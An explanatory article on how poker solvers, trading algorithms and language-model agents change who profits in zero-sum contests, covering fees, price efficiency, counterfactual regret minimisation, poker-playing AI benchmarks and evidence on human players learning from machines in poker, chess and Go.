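# How AI changes who wins in poker, trading and betting, and what that implies for the wider economy

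## Where winnings come from in a contest over a fixed pot

In poker, short-term trading and betting, people stake money against one another, and before fees the winners' gains equal the losers' losses. Poker players bet into a common pot on the strength of partly hidden cards, and the pot usually goes to one of them. A short-term trader buys a share, a currency or a futures contract, sells it within seconds or days, and profits if the people on the other side of those two deals got the price wrong. A bettor backs a horse, a team or an election result against a bookmaker, a pool of other bettors or a stranger on an exchange. In all three activities, the operator charges for taking part.

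Software has competed for this money for many years, alongside *professionals*, who play to earn an income, and *casual players*, who play for fun or with little preparation and lose on average. The three fields therefore offer an early look at what happens to skilled people and to amateurs when machines compete for the same income. It is harder to say how far the results apply to ordinary work, because nurses, for example, do not earn their wages by taking money from other nurses.

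The pot is fixed only in money, so people who lose money can still benefit from taking part. Harris (2015), in *Trading and Electronic Markets*, lists the reasons people trade without expecting to profit: savers move money from one year to another, companies shed risks, and gamblers get excitement and stories to tell. Someone who loses $50 in an enjoyable evening of cards may have spent it well. People who lose year after year need some such reason to keep playing or trading, and the winners depend on them.

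### The accounting identity

Two terms need exact meanings. A player's *edge* is what that player expects to win from opponents, per unit staked or per hand, before fees. The player's *return* is what is left on average: the edge, minus the venue's fee, plus any rebate the venue pays back. Every dollar of edge comes out of some opponent, so in money the edges of all the players sum to zero. It follows that

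**sum of all players' returns = − fees + rebates**

The total to be won does not depend on the players' skill. If every player at a table improves, or software replaces them all, the total stays the same and only the shares can change.

The fee is called rake in poker, takeout in pooled race betting and commission on an exchange, and a bookmaker builds it into the odds as a margin. Kalshi, a federally licensed American exchange for bets on future events, lists contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so one person might pay 50 cents for "yes" while another pays 50 cents for "no". Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, report that the exchange charged the person who accepts an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. At 50 cents the fee is 1.75 cents, so the two people together pay $1.0175 and get $1 back, whoever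 is right.

The identity holds for money but not for averages of percentage returns. If a 5-cent contract wins only 3% of the time, its buyers lose an average of 2 cents on every 5, or 40%. The people on the other side paid 95 cents and gain the same 2 cents, or about 2%. The gains and losses cancel, but the simple average of the two returns is a loss of about 19%. Bürgi and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Before fees, the participants "simply swap money", while the average contract returned minus 20%.

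Harris describes stock exchanges that charge a high fee to traders who accept a waiting offer and pay part of it as a rebate to the traders who posted the offer. Thanks to these rebates, a firm with no edge can have a positive return. Traders' combined return is still negative as long as the exchange pays out less than it collects.

A bookmaker takes the other side of the bet, so it counts as one more player, and it also sets the odds. Sports betting in Europe brings in gross revenue of about €21 billion, according to *Integrity at Stake* (2026). Gross revenue in betting usually means stakes minus winnings, so bettors as a group lost roughly that amount.

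Unlike day traders on the same exchanges, people who own shares for years can all gain together, because companies earn profits and pay them out or reinvest them. According to UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (2026), $1 invested in shares in 1900 had grown to $124,854 by the end of 2025, while $1 in Treasury bills had grown to $69. Consumer prices rose 38-fold over the same period, so shares grew by about 6.6% a year after inflation. On a $10,000 holding, that is about $2.50 per trading day. Someone who holds shares for an afternoon gets almost none of that growth, so for them the pot is effectively fixed.

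Long-term investors share a growing pot, but beating the market is still a zero-sum contest. Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, pointed out that people who hold the whole market earn the market's return, so everyone else, taken together, must earn it too before costs. One stock-picker can beat the market only if another falls behind. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, accepts this for a fixed set of securities over a single period, but objects that the market portfolio keeps changing. Companies issue and buy back shares, and passive holders have to trade to keep up, often at worse prices than well-informed investors get. Stock-pickers as a group can therefore earn more than passive holders. Pedersen, a principal at an investment firm that may use such methods, calls the size of the gain in practice an empirical question.

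### Six players and one fee

The identity has an unpleasant consequence for professionals, which an invented example of a six-player poker table can show. Poker players measure results in bb/100, the number of big blinds won per hundred hands, where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand. Each of the six players pays the house 5 bb/100. Two are professionals who each win 10 before fees, and the other four are casual players who each lose 5. After fees, each professional makes 5 and each casual player loses 10. With a $2 big blind, each professional earns $10 per hundred hands.

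Now suppose two more professionals, as strong as the first pair, replace two of the casual players. The two remaining casual players still lose 5 big blinds each before fees, so the four professionals share 10 big blinds. Each wins 2.5, pays 5 in fees, and ends up losing 2.5. The original pair play as well as before, but they have each gone from earning $10 to losing $5.

Running the same sum for every mix of players gives this:

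| Professionals | Casual players | Each professional's edge (bb/100) | Each professional's return (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +25 | +20 |
| 2 | 4 | +10 | +5 |
| 3 | 3 | +5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | +1 | −4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The house collects 30 in every row. In the bottom one, six excellent players pay it to watch them draw.

The table assumes that casual players lose at the same rate whoever they play, which probably understates their losses. If each casual player instead loses 2.5 to each professional present, then with four professionals the two casual players lose 10 apiece before fees and the professionals win 5 apiece. The professionals' return after fees is exactly zero. That is better than −2.5, but the new arrivals have still wiped out the original pair's income, and the casual players' return has worsened from −10 to −15.

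Harris likewise argues that well-informed traders in financial markets cannot profit from trading with one another. A professional's earnings depend on their skill relative to the other players, the number of weaker players, and the fee. A machine that plays well enough to take a seat changes both the professional's relative skill and the number of weaker players.

### Price efficiency

Unlike poker players, traders and bettors have a public price. If skilled people have already pushed that price to about the right level, an amateur who deals at it loses little more than the fee. *Price efficiency* is the degree to which prices or odds already reflect a given body of information, so that trading on that information earns nothing. Odds on a football match can be efficient with respect to the league table but not to an injury that only the team doctor knows about.

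The usual first test of a price is calibration, which means checking whether outcomes happen as often as the price implies. Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 2.00 on a home win, 3.40 on a draw and 4.00 on an away win. Decimal odds are the total payout per unit staked, so dividing 1 by each gives the chance at which a bet would break even: 50%, 29.4% and 25%. These add up to 104.4%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin. Scaling all three down in proportion gives 47.9%, 28.2% and 23.9%. The test then takes every match in which the home side's scaled chance was about 48% and counts the home wins. If those teams won about 48% of the time, the odds are calibrated, and a bettor who backed them all equally at 2.00 got back roughly 96 cents per dollar staked.

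Scaling in proportion is a guess about how the bookmaker spreads the margin. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026), which uses odds and results from 90,014 football matches, proposes lowering each break-even chance by an equal number of standard errors instead, which gives somewhat different probabilities from the same odds. Bookmakers also move their odds in response to demand, so they may deliberately offer odds on a popular team that don't match its true chance.

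*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) compared the last prices before tip-off on Kalshi, an exchange, with the results of 1,421 professional basketball games. If the prices were perfectly calibrated, a line fitted to results against prices would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The fitted line had a slope of 0.985 and an intercept of 0.006, very close to both values.

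Good calibration is a weaker property than efficiency. If home teams win 55% of the time in some league, a price of 55 cents on every home team would be perfectly calibrated, but anyone who knew which teams were good could profit all season. So Angelini and De Angelis also looked at how prices moved during games. They estimated each team's chances separately from the score, the clock and the pre-game price, and found that when this estimate moved by 10 percentage points in a minute, the market price moved by only about 6.4. The rest of the move tended to follow over the next several minutes. This error was predictable, but a trader who bought at the asking price and sold at the bid would have lost money, because the gap between the two prices was larger than the gain. A trader with lower costs might have done better.

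A venue that prices some bets accurately can still misprice others. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that prices on single games were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but poorly calibrated in its last ten minutes, and that the accuracy did not extend to parlays, which pay only if several results all come in. Cheap contracts on unlikely events can also be mispriced, though not consistently. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that on Polymarket, a large exchange where participants trade with one another, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, though the estimate was too noisy to rule out zero. In sports, such purchases made money.

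### Why prices cannot be perfect

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that competition cannot remove all the remaining errors if information costs something to gather. If prices contained everything worth knowing, a trader who pays for research could cancel it, read the price, and do just as well. Every trader would reason this way, so nobody would pay, and the price would no longer contain any research. A single trader who bought some could then make a large profit, so neither situation can last.

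Their way out is a market that is always slightly wrong. In the model, some traders pay a cost *c* to learn part of what determines an asset's payoff and the others see only the price. The price also moves for reasons unconnected to the payoff, which the authors call noise, and so the uninformed can never read it perfectly. People go on buying information until it is no longer worth the cost. As long as some traders pay and others do not, the balance comes out as

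**uncertainty for those who see only the price ÷ uncertainty for those who paid = e^(2ac)**

where uncertainty is the variance of the payoff and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *a* times *c* is 0.05, the uninformed face about 10.5% more variance than the informed. Halve the cost and the difference drops to about 5%.

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. Extra noise, such as new amateurs trading on hunches, makes information more profitable for a while. More people then buy information, and the price ends up as informative as before. On this account, amateurs' money attracts professionals until they have competed away the extra profit.

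Grossman and Stiglitz give two reasons why each informed trader earns less as more traders become informed. The price reveals more of what they know, and there are fewer uninformed traders per informed one to win from. The second effect also happened in poker. The first has no close counterpart there, because a casual poker player has no public price to rely on. This is a reason to expect amateurs to do better against strong competition in a market than in poker.

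If software makes research cheaper, the model predicts more accurate prices and a smaller advantage for those who do the research. When research costs very little, trading dries up because everyone believes much the same thing. But the proofs cover only one convenient set of assumptions about risk and probability, and the model assumes that everybody can buy the same information at the same cost. If three firms owned a forecasting system that nobody else could rent, they could keep their edge for a long time.

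### Teacher, opponent and house tool

Machines get into these contests by three routes, with different effects on the sums above.

Poker players can learn from a *solver*, a program that computes strategies close to equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. People mostly study its output away from the table and then play for themselves. Those who study win more money from those who don't, until most serious players have studied and the game resembles the lower rows of the table above.

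A machine can also be an opponent. An *automated player* decides and acts by itself, taking a seat at the table or a place in the queue of orders that a person might have had. It can play many games at once without sleeping, so the number of strong players can rise much faster than if each one had to spend years learning.

The venue can also use machines to set odds, spot cheating, or decide whose bets to accept. *Integrity at Stake* concerns a statistical method for detecting suspicious betting on football matches during play. Rules about who may bet matter as much as fees. Many sportsbooks limit or ban customers who win consistently. Polymarket does not, and Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* gives this as one reason the exchange appeals to quantitative traders.

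Much of the automation in these fields follows fixed rules. Harris gives the example of a hidden sell order that always sits one price step below the best offer in the market, a common tactic that requires speed and patience but no intelligence. From here on, "AI" refers only to solvers, models trained on data, and agents built on language models. The boundary is blurry, because traders often tune rule-based systems with machine learning and the newest agents are also given rules. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on Kalshi contracts, the agent receives the exchange's fee schedule, an instruction to trade only when the expected gain exceeds the fee, and advice to put no more than a fifth of its money into one position.

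## How a poker solver finds its strategy, and what that strategy earns

A chess program can judge a position by looking ahead from it, because both players see the whole board. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so the value of a bet also depends on how the bettor plays other hands. If someone bets heavily only with strong hands, opponents learn to fold, and those hands stop earning much.

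In game theory, an *information set* is the group of all situations that a player cannot tell apart. In Kuhn poker, a teaching game with three cards, a player who holds the queen may face the jack or the king. Those two situations form one information set, so the player has to act the same way in both. A strategy lists a probability for every action at every information set, such as "raise 30% of the time, call 70%". A *mixed* strategy gives more than one action a nonzero probability.

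Mixing limits how much a bet reveals about a player's hand. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* that a player may have to bet some weak hands to keep the bets unpredictable, and may check a stronger hand that can win without a bet. Any two actions that a player mixes in equilibrium must earn the same on average, or the player would do better by always choosing the more profitable one.

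### A bet on the last round

Suppose all the cards are out and the pot is 100. One player, the bettor, holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. The other, the caller, holds a hand in between. The bettor can bet 100 or check. After a check, the stronger hand takes the pot. After a bet, the caller can call or fold. Winnings are counted from this point, so a player who takes the pot without a call wins 100.

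The bettor should always bet the unbeatable hand, since a call brings in another 100 and a fold costs nothing. How often to bluff depends on the caller's odds. A caller risks 100 to win 200 (the pot plus the bet), so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. The caller should always fold if bluffs are rarer than that and always call if they are more common. In equilibrium the bettor bluffs with half of the worthless hands, so that exactly one bet in three is a bluff.

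The caller, in turn, calls just often enough that bluffing earns nothing on average. A bluff wins 100 if the caller folds and loses 100 if the caller calls, so the caller calls half the time. The unbeatable hand then wins 100 half the time and 200 half the time, for an average of 150. The bettor holds that hand half the time, so the bettor earns 75 on average and the caller gets the other 25 of the pot.

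### Regret matching, step by step

Full poker games are far too large for this kind of algebra. Most solvers use *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues introduced in 2007, or a later variant. The program plays both sides of the game against itself over many iterations. After each one, it compares every action at every information set with the mix of actions it used there, and adds the difference to a running total called *regret*:

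**regret for an action = sum over iterations of (what the action would have earned − what the mix in use earned)**

A positive total belongs to an action that the program should have used more. *Regret matching* converts the totals into the next strategy:

**probability of an action next time = its positive regret ÷ the sum of all positive regrets at that information set**

Actions with zero or negative regret get no probability. If no action has positive regret, the program gives all of them an equal chance.

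In the last-round bet, for example, a solver might start with a poor pair of strategies, in which the bettor bluffs with 80% of worthless hands and the caller folds 60% of the time.

1. A bluff wins 100 six times in ten and loses 100 four times, for an average of 20. Checking a worthless hand earns 0. The bettor's current mix earns 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the regret is 20 − 16 = 4 for bluffing and 0 − 16 = −16 for checking. Only bluffing is positive, and next time the bettor always bluffs.
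2. The caller meets an unbeatable hand in 50% of deals and a bluff in 40%. Calling every bet would therefore earn 0.4 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 30 per deal, and folding earns 0. The current mix earns 0.4 × 30 = 12. Regret is 18 for calling and −12 for folding, so next time the caller always calls.
3. In the second iteration every bluff runs into a call and loses 100. Checking would have earned 0, so its regret rises by 100, from −16 to 84, while the regret for bluffing stays at 4. In the third iteration the bettor bluffs with only 4 ÷ 88 = 4.5% of worthless hands.

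The caller does better to fold against so few bluffs, and after enough folding, bluffs become profitable again. Each side keeps overshooting, but the average of each player's strategy over all the iterations approaches the equilibrium, in which one player bluffs half the time and the other calls half the time.

"Counterfactual" refers to the weights in the second step. The program weights each value by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that decision, and it leaves out the player's own choices. It can then keep learning about lines of play that the player's current strategy avoids. (The bettor's weight in the first step is one half for both actions, so it cancels.)

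Tracking regret for each action at each information set takes far less memory than tracking it for each complete strategy. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a six-card test game with only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 complete strategies, even counting only those that don't randomise. No program could track regret for that many strategies. It doesn't need to, because when the regrets for the individual actions are all small, the regret for the whole strategy is small too.

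### Why averaging works for two players

With regret matching, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of iterations, whatever the opponent does, so the average regret per iteration shrinks towards zero.

Suppose that after many iterations the bettor has won 74 per hand on average and both players' average regret is down to 2. Then no fixed strategy would have won the bettor more than 76 per hand against the strategies the caller used. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against a series of opposing strategies as it does against their average, so nothing can win more than 76 against the caller's average strategy. Likewise, no fixed strategy would have held the bettor below 72, so the bettor's average strategy wins at least 72 against any opponent. If both players use their average strategies, neither can gain more than 4 per hand by switching, and more iterations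 lower that limit.

The argument uses one number, 74, to describe both players' results, which works only because one player's gain is the other's loss. With three players, knowing what one won is not enough to work out how much each of the others lost. Averaging also loses the connection between opponents' choices. Suppose two opponents bluff in the same iterations and hold back in the same iterations. Their average strategies show only that each bluffs half the time. If they then play those averages independently, half the time one bluffs while the other holds back, a situation the third player never trained against.

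Even an exact equilibrium strategy gives a player weaker protection against two or more opponents than against one. Imagine three people who each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that person pays each of them 1. Choosing at random is an equilibrium, and everybody breaks even on average. But if two of the players always show heads, the third, still choosing at random, pays out 2 in half the games and loses 1 per game on average. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can't reduce an equilibrium player's average winnings by changing strategy.

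### Safe play and profitable play

In the last-round game, the table gives the bettor's average winnings for three ways of playing worthless hands:

| Worthless hands | Caller always folds | Caller folds 60% | Caller folds 50% | Caller always calls | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff half (equilibrium) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Always bet | 100 | 80 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Never bluff | 50 | 70 | 75 | 100 | 25 |

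A strategy's *exploitability* is how much less than the game's equilibrium value it earns against the opponent that does best against it. Always betting earns 50 against someone who always calls, 25 less than the equilibrium value of 75.

Against a caller who folds 60% of the time, the equilibrium bettor still earns 75. A bettor who spots the habit and bets every hand earns 80. But if the caller catches on and calls every bet, a bettor who keeps betting every hand earns only 50.

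So equilibrium play earns nothing from this error. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of mistake in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. In a frequency mistake, a player uses actions that belong in the equilibrium strategy but in the wrong proportions, like the caller who folds 60% of the time. This costs nothing until an opponent adjusts to it. An expected-value mistake loses money even against an opponent who never adjusts. For example, a bettor who checks the unbeatable hand against the equilibrium caller earns 100 instead of 150. Expected-value mistakes are hard to avoid in full-scale poker, so a player using an equilibrium strategy makes money there without trying to read the opponent.

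Commercial solvers now support both approaches. GTO Wizard, the company behind the benchmark, takes its name from "game-theory optimal", the poker term for equilibrium play. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes a feature called nodelocking in the company's solver for pot-limit Omaha, another form of poker. Users can hold an opponent's mistakes constant and look for the strategy that profits most from them. In the example above, if a user locked the caller into folding 60% of the time, the solver would advise always betting.

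For an undergraduate thesis, Li (2026) built a poker program that shifts between safe and exploitative play. It did not beat Slumbot, a strong program that plays close to equilibrium, but one version won much more than Slumbot did against opponents with obvious weaknesses. The second result may matter more to a professional, who can choose a table with weak opponents.

### From Cepheus to Pluribus

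Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that their program Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10^14 decision points. They used a variant of the method above that resets negative regret to zero, so an action that starts to work is used again immediately. The computation took 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 cores each. In theory, only the average strategy is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, but in this run the latest strategy was less exploitable than the average, so they kept the latest one.

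Cepheus's exploitability is about a tenth of a big blind per hundred hands (0.1 bb/100). An opponent who knew its every weakness and played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The calculation also proved that the dealer has an advantage, worth about 9 bb/100. On average, an equilibrium player therefore loses to another from the non-dealer seat, and the two break even before the venue's fee if they take turns as dealer.

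Cepheus also played visitors to a public website. To separate skill from luck, Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 most active usernames by their results in half of their hands, then measured their losses in the other half. The bottom fifth lost 22.5 bb/100 and the top fifth lost 8.7. Bowling and colleagues say a professional usually aims to win 5 bb/100 against a weaker player. The visitors had nothing at stake, and probably few were professionals, but Cepheus beat all five groups using the same fixed strategy against everyone.

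Other programs went on to no-limit hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes. Its game tree has more than 10^164 nodes, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which is far too many to store a complete strategy. Strong programs therefore work with simplified versions of the game and recompute parts of the strategy as a hand develops. In 2018 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Libratus, which used more than 15 million core-hours, had beaten top professionals at the two-player game. In 2019 their program Pluribus played at a superhuman level against several opponents at once, even though the two-player guarantee does not hold there.

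### How far ahead today's solvers are

GTO Wizard's agent calculates its strategy during play, using a model trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, report that in 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands, give or take 4.1. That is a very wide margin, and they put a strong professional's win rate at about 5. The two rates come from different opponents, though, so the agent isn't necessarily four times as good as a professional.

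Because of luck, measuring a player's win rate takes many hands. The benchmark applies a statistical correction that removes much of the luck without favouring either side, so it needs only a tenth as many hands. Each language model plays 5,000 two-player hands against the agent, starting every hand with 200 big blinds. The models receive a text description of the hand and cannot use a calculator or solver.

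In the March 2026 results, the best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, released two years and nine months earlier, lost 136. A program that always folded when it could not check lost about 65, roughly half as much as GPT-4. GPT-4o did no better than that program.

Some of the newer models' errors were basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four with two more fours on the board but reasoned as if it had king-queen and nothing else.

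The models also mix their play too little. Before the shared cards came out, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. Provost and colleagues point out that their agent does not adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark does not exploit this weakness. Such a test can miss a large weakness. Bowling and colleagues found that a limit poker program from 2009 lost only 1.9 bb/100 to Cepheus, yet a perfect opponent could have taken 44 bb/100 from it.

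### Language models with expert rules, and against each other

*PokerSkill*, published in May 2026, tested newer models and found an inexpensive way to improve them. The method uses a library of rules covering about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. Ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, picks out the rules that apply, and narrows the choice to a few sensible actions, and the language model chooses one of them.

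The table gives losses to GTO Wizard's agent in bb/100. Slumbot's figure comes from the 2022 match, and most of the recent scores have a standard error of 2 to 4.

| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard's agent (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 13.2 |
| PokerSkill's rules, no language model | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 alone | 16.0 |
| Slumbot | 19.4 |
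| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 20.4 |
| Always fold | 64.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | 136.2 |

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and combining them cut the loss by more than half. Li and colleagues call the system "solver-free" because it does not consult a solver during play. However, the experts who wrote the rules had spent years studying solver strategies, so the rules include much of what they learned from solvers. Wang and colleagues used solver output directly, converting 250 million solver decisions into short written rules. Showing models the relevant rule roughly halved the gap between how often they chose each action and how often the solver did. Their method needs the solver to analyse each situation first, so it is more useful for study than for live play.

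Later models have been rated on games against one another. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 28 models on two-player no-limit matches of 100 hands, with data up to 8 October. GPT-6 Astra came first with 439 points, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412. The 27-point gap between Astra and GPT-5.5 implies that Astra would win about 54% of their matches, and the margins of error overlap. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which rank near the top across the ten games in the suite, have no poker rating. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra looks small compared with that from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3, though ratings against other models may miss improvements that would show up in a comparison with a solver.

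One model can do better than another in a tournament between models but worse against GTO Wizard's agent. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 900,000 hands between ten models, which played each set of deals twice with the seats swapped to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 bb/100, more than twice GTO Wizard's margin over Slumbot, largely because its opponents were weak. Grok 4 won 27.1 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2. Against GTO Wizard's agent, Gemini 3 Pro lost about 30, while Grok 4 lost about 60, nearly as much as it would have lost by folding every hand.

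Part of that reversal may be noise, and the two tests used different starting stacks. But Grok 4's tournament record resembles that of the bettor who always bets. It had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents and made its money by beating the weak ones heavily, above all GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. A player like that can do well against weak opponents and badly against strong ones.

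No humans played in any of these model tests, so they don't show how much a language model would win from casual players. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill costs about 30 cents a hand, or $30 per hundred hands. With a $2 big blind, it would have to win 15 bb/100 to cover its own cost, before any fee to the house. In the tests by Plomecka and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's cost works out at about $56 per hundred hands. Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated only 62 points lower, cost less than $4, or under 2 bb/100 at the same stakes.

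## What solvers and bots did to human poker players

In 2015 a program that approximates ideal no-limit strategy went on sale to ordinary poker players for $249. To judge its effect, we need to know who was winning beforehand. *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015) uses a good record of this, a year of hands bought from a company that collected them at a large poker site and sold them to players who wanted to study their opponents. The hands were played from October 2009 to September 2010 at no-limit hold'em tables with big blinds of $0.25, $2 and $10. Counting each hand once for every player dealt in, the data contain 456 million player-hands from about 611,000 accounts.

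Over the year, 32% of the accounts made a profit, and 37.5% would have without the house's rake. The busiest 1% of accounts played 58.5% of the hands, and 59% of accounts played fewer than 100 hands each.

### Two averages of the same losses

The average account lost 104 big blinds per 100 hands after rake. But when Potter van Loon and colleagues divided all the big blinds lost by all the hands played, the loss was only 6.6 big blinds per 100 hands.

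The first figure counts every account equally, however briefly its owner played. Suppose one player loses 40 big blinds in 50 hands and quits, while another wins 40 over 5,000 hands. Their rates are −80 and +0.8 bb/100, which average about −40, although together they broke even. In real data, quitting pulls the average down because beginners who quickly lose their first deposit often stop, which leaves their very low rate fixed, while lucky beginners play on and dilute their streak with later hands. Practice may also make regular players better. Even before rake, when winnings and losses cancel exactly, the average account's rate was −88 bb/100.

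The per-hand figure is the right measure of the flow of money. Winnings before rake sum to zero, so the 6.6 big blinds are the average rake. The same division for each level of stakes shows how little was left for good players. The last column gives the average edge in the second half of the year for accounts that ranked in the top tenth in the first half.

| Big blind | Average rake (bb/100) | Top tenth's later edge (bb/100) |
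|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| $2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| $10 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

For every hundred hands at the $2 tables, the top tenth of players won about $12 from their opponents, while the average player paid about $10 in rake. At the $0.25 tables, the average rake was larger than what the top tenth won from opponents. Good players did somewhat better than this comparison suggests, because they tend to enter fewer pots and so pay less rake, and some received rebates. But their margins were thin even before anyone could buy a solver.

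The ranking covers accounts that played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, ordered by win rate relative to its uncertainty. With all stakes combined, each tenth of the ranking did worse per hand in the next six months than the tenth above it. About 21% of the top tenth finished there again, twice what chance would give. Nine of the ten tenths made money before rake in the second six months, and most of that money must have come from people outside the ranking, who had played little or not at all in the first six.

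However, it takes many hands for skill to show in a player's results. Potter van Loon and colleagues ranked accounts by earlier results, then compared hands drawn at random from the best 1% and the worst 1%. The player from the best group was behind the other 43% of the time after 100 hands, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. They estimated that skill outweighs luck after about 1,500 hands, or 19 to 25 hours at a single table. A casual player can therefore lose steadily for weeks without noticing, and a strong player may have losing weeks despite playing well.

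### What players say solvers changed

The $249 program was PioSOLVER, written by Piotrek Lopusiewicz, a Polish programmer who used to play online. Keith Romer interviewed him and several leading professionals for a 2022 *New York Times Magazine* article, excerpted in New Savanna's *It seems that AI has solved poker* (2022). Romer reported that high-stakes games had become much tougher because the best players had lost much of their advantage over the merely good ones. In most lower-stakes games, people played much as before.

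Koon, a professional player, spends a good part of each week working out why a solver makes its choices, since the program gives no reasons. He compared the material to a 100,000-page book. Doug Polk, who won tens of millions of dollars and largely retired in 2017, complained that the game now rewards memory over creative problem-solving. Liv Boeree, another former professional, said in Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It* that poker went from a "fuzzy art to a hard science". Lopusiewicz was unsympathetic, saying that players like Polk had long used software to search opponents' past hands for weaknesses and objected only when somebody brought a better tool.

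These accounts agree with one another and with the theory, but they come from a handful of people at the top of the game. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2009–10 count for the years since 2015. Provost and colleagues give a figure of 5 bb/100 for strong professionals today, but they don't tie it to particular stakes or opponents, so it can't replace a new count. If Romer's sources are right, the top tenth at the $10 tables should now be winning less than 4.1 bb/100, and fewer of them should be staying on top from one half-year to the next. Results at the $0.25 tables should be much the same as in 2009–10, unless bots have changed them.

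### Learning from machines in chess and Go

Researchers have measured how training with machines affects players in chess and Go, where complete records survive and a strong program can grade every move. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but a Western embargo on electronics helped keep the machines out of the Soviet Union until about 1989. *Training with AI*, by Gaessler and Piezunka, used this delay as a natural experiment. If the machines helped, Western players should have pulled ahead after 1977 and lost their extra advantage after 1989.

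Among about 20,000 tournament chess players between 1970 and 2000, access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points. Elo is the standard scale of chess strength, on which a novice has about 800 points and a world champion nearly 2,900. An 11-point gain raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. Gaessler and Piezunka knew which players lived where the computers were on sale, but not who owned one, so the gain for people who practised on them was probably larger.

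Two other results suggest the machines were responsible. The gain went to players who were weaker than the best computer on sale at the time, and it was larger where chess events were scarce and human practice partners presumably harder to find. A third test gave weaker evidence. Early computers were better practice for playing White, and Western players' moves did improve more with White than with Black, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

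Chess players with access to computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win, and Gaessler and Piezunka think this is because computers rarely blunder. Poker players who study only equilibrium play face a similar risk, because they may not learn to spot an opponent who folds too often.

In Go, programs went from amateur strength to far beyond any human within a few years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) graded 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, it used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The quality of human play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

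Players also played new sequences of moves earlier in the game, and these moves got better. Before 2016, a move that began a sequence never seen before scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points.

Memorising the program's moves can't fully explain why Go professionals improved. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has played before. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's line. These results are encouraging for anyone who studies a solver, since few poker hands repeat exactly either.

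The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, provide a better test by using young men's military service in South Korea as a natural experiment. According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), players in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, so the comparison probably does not fully isolate the effect of the software.

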